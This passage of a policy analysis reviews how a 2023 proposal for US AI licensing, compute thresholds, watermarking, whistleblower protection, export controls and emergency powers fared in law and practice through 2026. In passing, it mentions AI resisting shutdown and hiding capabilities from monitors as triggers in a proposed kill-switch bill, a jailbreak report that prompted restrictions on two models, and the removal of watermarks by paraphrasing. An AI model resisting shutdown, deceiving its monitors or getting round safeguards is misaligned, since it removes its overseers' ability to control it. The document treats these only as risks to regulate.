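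A developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the model's weights (the trained model's parameters) and deployment. Each permit is specific, so the developer would have to apply again to add substantially to the hardware, add features that the training permit didn't mention, or substantially change who uses the model. The fast-track form is under two pages long and lists examples such as fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz objected that this sorts systems by their use, when the danger comes from their capabilities.

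A randomly chosen panel of three human officials, whom the bill calls "AI Judges", decides each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. A rejected company can appeal to a fixed board, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought it was backwards to give the company these extra chances, because the worst mistake here is to approve a dangerous model. Criminal courts give the accused several chances because the worst mistake there is to punish an innocent person.

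Mowshowitz was also uneasy about how the judges would decide. They score an application on factors that include the applicant's reputation and its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", so a company could meet every stated requirement and still not get a permit. He saw that this could shut out newcomers or anyone the government disliked, which is close to what Larks had feared. But he also thought companies would game purely technical rules, so he had no clearly better alternative.

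The bill includes safeguards against regulatory capture. Senior agency staff could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier company in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz wondered if these rules were too harsh.

The penalties may give a developer who expects to be refused a permit a reason not to apply. Training a model after the agency has refused a permit is a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, but using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanour punishable by at most a year.

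Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have had difficulty getting approval. The bill requires the judges to weigh their benefits fairly and forbids automatic decisions, but it also scores deployment plans on measures such as tracing the model's outputs, monitoring it and shutting it down, which a developer can't do once the weights are public. Mowshowitz counted failures on five of eight criteria and concluded that nobody could consistently approve the release of a high-concern open model. He supported that result, but it means critics of the 2023 definition were right about where the policy was heading.

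Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is when the government forbids speech before it happens, which American courts very rarely allow. Commenting on CAIP's earlier launch announcement, one reader thought that Congress's power over interstate commerce would cover almost any regulation of AI, and another replied that it doesn't extend to prior restraint on speech. Mowshowitz dismissed Duffield as someone who cries wolf about every bill, but that doesn't address the objection. The objection is probably strongest against the permits for open weights, since releasing them amounts to publishing a file, and weakest against the hardware permits. A court would have to settle the cases in between.

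Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation of his career and attacked the agency's power to write rules, which makes Larsen's changeable definition possible. Under the bill, if Congress struck down one of the agency's rules, the agency could change one threshold or consequence by 20% and reissue it as a new rule. Mowshowitz agreed that this provision should be removed. The bill also states that Congress intends to grant such broad authority, because the Supreme Court sometimes strikes down major rules when it doubts this.

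Mowshowitz still strongly agreed with seven of what he took to be the bill's eleven core ideas, and called the bill a serious and thoughtful draft. An acquaintance of his with political experience thought it "a very good v1", but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake for practical reasons, such as staffing and enforcement. Larsen had already allowed for that in 2023.

### Private auditors and a billion-dollar exemption

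CAIP published a second version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow AI with limited uses. The 2023 limit appears to have been $10 million. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would need independent auditors to certify that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit.

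This gives the agency much less to do, and the high exemption threshold excludes most hobbyists and academics. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, private auditing brings back the problem of capture in another form. The timing of the permits is a bigger departure from Larsen's mandate. CAIP's announcement describes permits for deployment and doesn't mention permits for training, whereas Larsen wanted to prevent people from creating smarter-than-human systems at all. A deployment permit doesn't address internal use or theft, the two dangers that led Anderljung and colleagues to consider licensing training as well.

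CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2025) invited congressional offices to use part or all of its text. According to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy*, CAIP worked with Congress until May 2025, then ceased most active operations because it lacked funds.

### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have written compute thresholds into rules that are much less demanding than licensing. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the government. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order.

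The European law most resembles the definition in Larsen's post. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, including parameters, training data, benchmark results and number of users. In California, by contrast, SB 53's backers narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They removed independent audits and the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation, and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. A state department must report every year from 2027 on whether the thresholds need updating, according to an October analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025). These reports only advise the legislature, so the definition can still change only as fast as legislators act, which is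 what Larsen wanted to avoid.

The delay matters because the capability that a FLOP threshold corresponds to changes quickly. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in autumn 2023 would take about 4.6 × 10^23 three years later, less than half the lowest threshold in CAIP's 2024 bill. With the 2.5-fold yearly improvement that Larsen assumed, it would still take 6.4 × 10^24. Changes in model design can have a similar effect. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens, so CAIP's abandoned token criterion would also have become outdated.

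The Carnegie Endowment saw the same weakness in SB 53. It warned that better algorithms could let developers train more capable and riskier models on less than 10^26 FLOP, and California's definition of a frontier model would not cover those models.

LawAI, a legal research group, defends thresholds as useful though imperfect, and points out that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66 is also somewhat arbitrary. The comparison is fair but limited, because the danger of training a model with 10^26 FLOP changes from year to year, while the danger of driving at 65 stays about the same.

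An alternative is to regulate companies instead of models. In 2023, a reader of CAIP's launch announcement suggested that the law cover any organisation with an AI compute budget above $100 million. In June 2025, another Carnegie Endowment paper argued at length for regulating companies, partly because criteria based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date. SB 53 already takes this approach in part. It requires each company it covers to publish a company-wide plan for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of covered companies at about five to eight, including Anthropic. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July, defines AI development spending as a legal term and has licensed private assessors review "very large" frontier developers. It resembles CAIP's 2025 bill in both respects.

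Regulating companies works well while only a few rich ones can build the most dangerous models. Larsen wrote in 2023 that a key challenge would be the growing number of people able to build a system of any given capability. If a model is dangerous when a large company trains it for $1 billion, and costs fall sixfold a year, then three years later a small company can train its equivalent for under $5 million, without reaching a spending limit meant for large companies.

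## What became of the seven national proposals

Congress has not created the agency Larsen wanted. The parts of his plan that took effect came from presidents, the Commerce Department, California and the European Union. The presidential measures have been the least durable because a new president can revoke them on the first day in office, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

### A body that follows AI development

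On 30 October 2023, six weeks after the post, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required AI companies to give the government some of the information that Larsen's regulator would have collected. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model above the order's compute threshold had to report its training plans, its protection of the weights against theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the general one. Because the reporting duties began with training, officials could learn about a dangerous model well before its release. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

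The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It tests models that developers agree to share, but it cannot require them to share any.

Trump returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

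Officials who can examine the model should learn more than they would from a company's report. But the order covers much less than Larsen's regulator would have. It doesn't cover a model that could help design a pathogen, or deceive the people overseeing it, unless the model is also good at hacking. Officials also get access late, when the developer has already trained the model and is preparing to release it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration finished the scheme's details in early August but refused to publish them.

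On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its four parts: internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

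The accord is not binding, but it now has deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's own board, so the government learns more through the accord only if the company shares them.

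### Watermarking and traceability

A watermark is a hidden signal in an AI's output. One method for text makes the model favour half of its vocabulary, and a secret key determines which half for each word. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would be favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, so whoever holds the key can be nearly certain that the model wrote it. In a 20-word passage, the same proportion would be 13 favoured words, which often happens by chance. A user can also remove the signal by having another program paraphrase the text, and anyone running an open-weight model can turn it off.

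Larsen wanted to use such signals to match outputs to "specific AI models and developers". Stein-Perlman objected in the comments that watermarking was mostly an unsolved technical problem and that there was no good existing practice for the government to impose. He assumed Larsen meant developers should do the little that anyone knew how to do.

The European Union's AI Act takes roughly that approach. Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as machine-made, in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. The mark need not identify which system made the content. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement, though the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to give systems already on the market more time.

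California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, comes closer to Larsen's idea. It covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and after a delay it also took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must embed their name, the system's name and version, and the time of creation in images, video and audio. They must also offer a free detection tool. The law does not cover text, but a dangerous model's instructions for a weapon or code for a cyberattack would probably be text.

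In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, from July 2023, seven companies had already promised to develop watermarking. A December 2025 order by Trump threatens some state rules, though it cannot cancel a state law by itself. As Morrison Foerster (2025) explained, Trump directed the Commerce Department to list conflicting state AI laws and refer them to a task force that could challenge them in court. The order singled out laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

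Even perfect traceability would do little to stop a catastrophe, since it identifies the model after someone has used it. A forum commenter had made a similar point about *Policymaking in the Pause*, an April 2023 brief by the Future of Life Institute that proposed ways to track leaked models. They asked what Meta could have done if its leaked Llama model had carried a watermark.

### Whistleblower protection

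Larsen gave whistleblower protection a single line, and one reader called the idea promising and neglected. California has since made it law as part of SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

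The protection applies only to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while working on a training run would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. This is a serious gap for Larsen's purpose, because the most dangerous development might be legal.

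The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the country who report a substantial danger to public safety or national security. It would also stop employers from using contracts to make workers give up these protections.

### Export controls on the A800 and H800

The A800 and H800 were chips Nvidia made for China. The US export rule of October 2022 applied to chips that met two thresholds, one for calculation and one for the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. The calculation score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia cut the data exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the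 calculating speed the same, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the more powerful H100.

On 17 October 2023, a month after Larsen's post, the Commerce Department removed the data exchange threshold. After that, both chips needed an export licence because of their calculation scores alone. The government adopted this measure more exactly than any other in the post. Larsen hoped such controls would stop countries with inadequate AI governance from building dangerous systems "for a significant period".

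Biden's last expansion of the controls, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have extended chip licensing to much of the world. The Trump administration withdrew it that May and promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In April 2025 the administration had also restricted sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule, but in July it said it would license them. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

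In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to match, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed. The H200 scores about 15,800, the same as the H800, and has more memory. So the licence requirement Larsen asked for remained, but officials could now approve chips better than the ones he wanted to keep out of China.

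### Emergency powers

The regulator Larsen proposed could have ordered a single developer to cease and desist. If the risk was great enough, it could also have started a moratorium on developing, deploying and spreading potentially dangerous systems. The President and eventually Congress would then confirm the moratorium. CAIP's 2024 bill instead had the President act first, with the power to declare an emergency for up to a year. This guards against an overzealous agency but loses time if the President hesitates. The one-year limit was also new, since the moratorium in Larsen's post had no fixed end date.

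Congress passed neither version. But on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off public access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, by applying export controls to them. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. A company that cannot check every user's nationality has little choice but to withdraw the product from everyone. The models returned on 1 July.

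The legal basis was weak. A Harvard Law Review blog essay pointed out that the Commerce Department had said that "potential access" to an output that doesn't exist yet is not a release of technology. Putting the models on the department's list of controlled items would have been more suitable, and was possible in principle. But the category that would have covered model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had dropped a year earlier.

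Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The government had no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous to release. Officials were also already in a dispute with Anthropic, so it was hard to tell whether they were acting for safety or to punish the company.

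The episode shows that the US government can take a frontier model off the market very quickly, which few people would have assumed in 2023. But the government restricted access to finished models, while Larsen wanted it to be able to stop a developer from building such a model at all.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would give the government the legal power to order a shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security could use it after a "covered incident". This includes unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. It also includes an AI resisting a shutdown or hiding a capability from its monitors, so the government could act before anyone died. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't respond within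 five days, the request would count as refused, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and the Secretary would update the definitions every year, much as Larsen wanted. Its main weakness for Larsen is that it applies only if a company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. It appears to exclude models that are still in training or that developers use only internally. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. That would cripple a company near the revenue threshold, but one with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to wait. The Attorney General could also sue to enforce the order.

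Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would set a much higher bar for blocking a model. The government would first have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court hearing would protect developers from the kind of decision Anthropic faced in June, but the government might struggle to prove its case before the catastrophe was under way.

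### Tracking hardware inside the United States

Larsen thought that if the regulator knew who owned the largest computing clusters, nobody could build advanced AI in total secrecy. Biden's 2023 order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15.

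That was a high threshold. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. A cluster a tenth as large could do the same in a few months, and its owner would have had to report the model but not the hardware. Someone willing to hide a training run could therefore have used a cluster the government had no record of.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent. Every quarter, companies would have told the department about large training runs and clusters they planned for the next six months, and they would have had 30 days to answer its questions. The department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order behind it. Larsen meant hardware tracking to support both the emergency powers and the licences, so its loss matters more than its low place in his list suggests. In June 2026 the government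 could find Mythos and Fable because Anthropic was selling them, but it could not find a secret project that way.

### Licensing without a statute

Trump's June 2026 order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

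Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, calls this a de facto licensing system. In his Center for American Progress article, he argues that what happened to Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion, so the criticism does not come only from progressives, who could be expected to criticise Trump. The administration disputes it. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that officials had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models, and that a White House official denied giving approvals for releases. That denial is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, at least for GPT-5.6.

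The current system has little in common with Larsen's proposal beyond the power to say no. His regulator would have published criteria, ruled on applications before training and had independent licensing judges. Officials have instead intervened just before or after release, mostly over concerns about hacking. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser whom PYMNTS quoted, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" and blamed the administration for not hiring the necessary experts earlier.

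The secrecy also makes Larks's worry about ideological control more pressing. Conner gives the example of a president who lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election but not the other's. A statute with published standards would not rule this out, but it would give the excluded party standards to appeal to. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit scheme that had no plausible basis in law. That protects a company only if it sues, and a company that needs approval for its next model has a reason not to sue.

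Conner proposes a remedy fairly close to Larsen's. He wants Congress to consider a clear, temporary power to restrict AI models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

### The question of influence

Larsen's post is unlikely to have shaped the federal measures of October 2023, given the dates. Four days before he published it, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the administration as moving "urgently on regulatory action". The press had reported in June 2023 that the Commerce Department was considering restrictions on the A800. The June 2026 order was a response to Mythos.

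CAIP had a more direct route to lawmakers because it worked with congressional offices until 2025. Its bills resemble some later ones, such as the FRONTIER Act, but *Policymaking in the Pause* had recommended outside audits, controls on computing power and national AI agencies before CAIP existed. The shared ideas are therefore weak evidence that CAIP influenced the later bills. Copied wording, or an account from someone who drafted one of those bills, would be much stronger evidence.

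The table gives the closest counterpart to each of the seven measures and its legal standing.

| Larsen's measure | Closest counterpart | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Body that follows AI development | 2023 reporting duties; federal testing institute; 2026 pre-release access; White House accord | Reporting duties revoked in January 2025; the rest voluntary on paper |
| Watermarking and traceability | EU AI Act, Article 50; California's SB 942 | Binding law in the EU and California; voluntary company pledges at federal level |
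| Whistleblower protection | California's SB 53; AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Binding law in California for some safety staff; federal version a bill |
| Export controls on A800 and H800 | Commerce Department rule of October 2023 | Binding rule, with a looser licensing policy from January 2026 |
| Emergency powers | Export controls on Mythos and Fable; AI Kill Switch Act | Improvised use of existing law; dedicated power only a bill |
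| Tracking domestic hardware | Cluster reporting in the 2023 order; proposed rule of 2024 | Order revoked in January 2025, before the rule was final |
| Licensing | Government clearance of some releases since June 2026 | Informal practice without a licensing statute |
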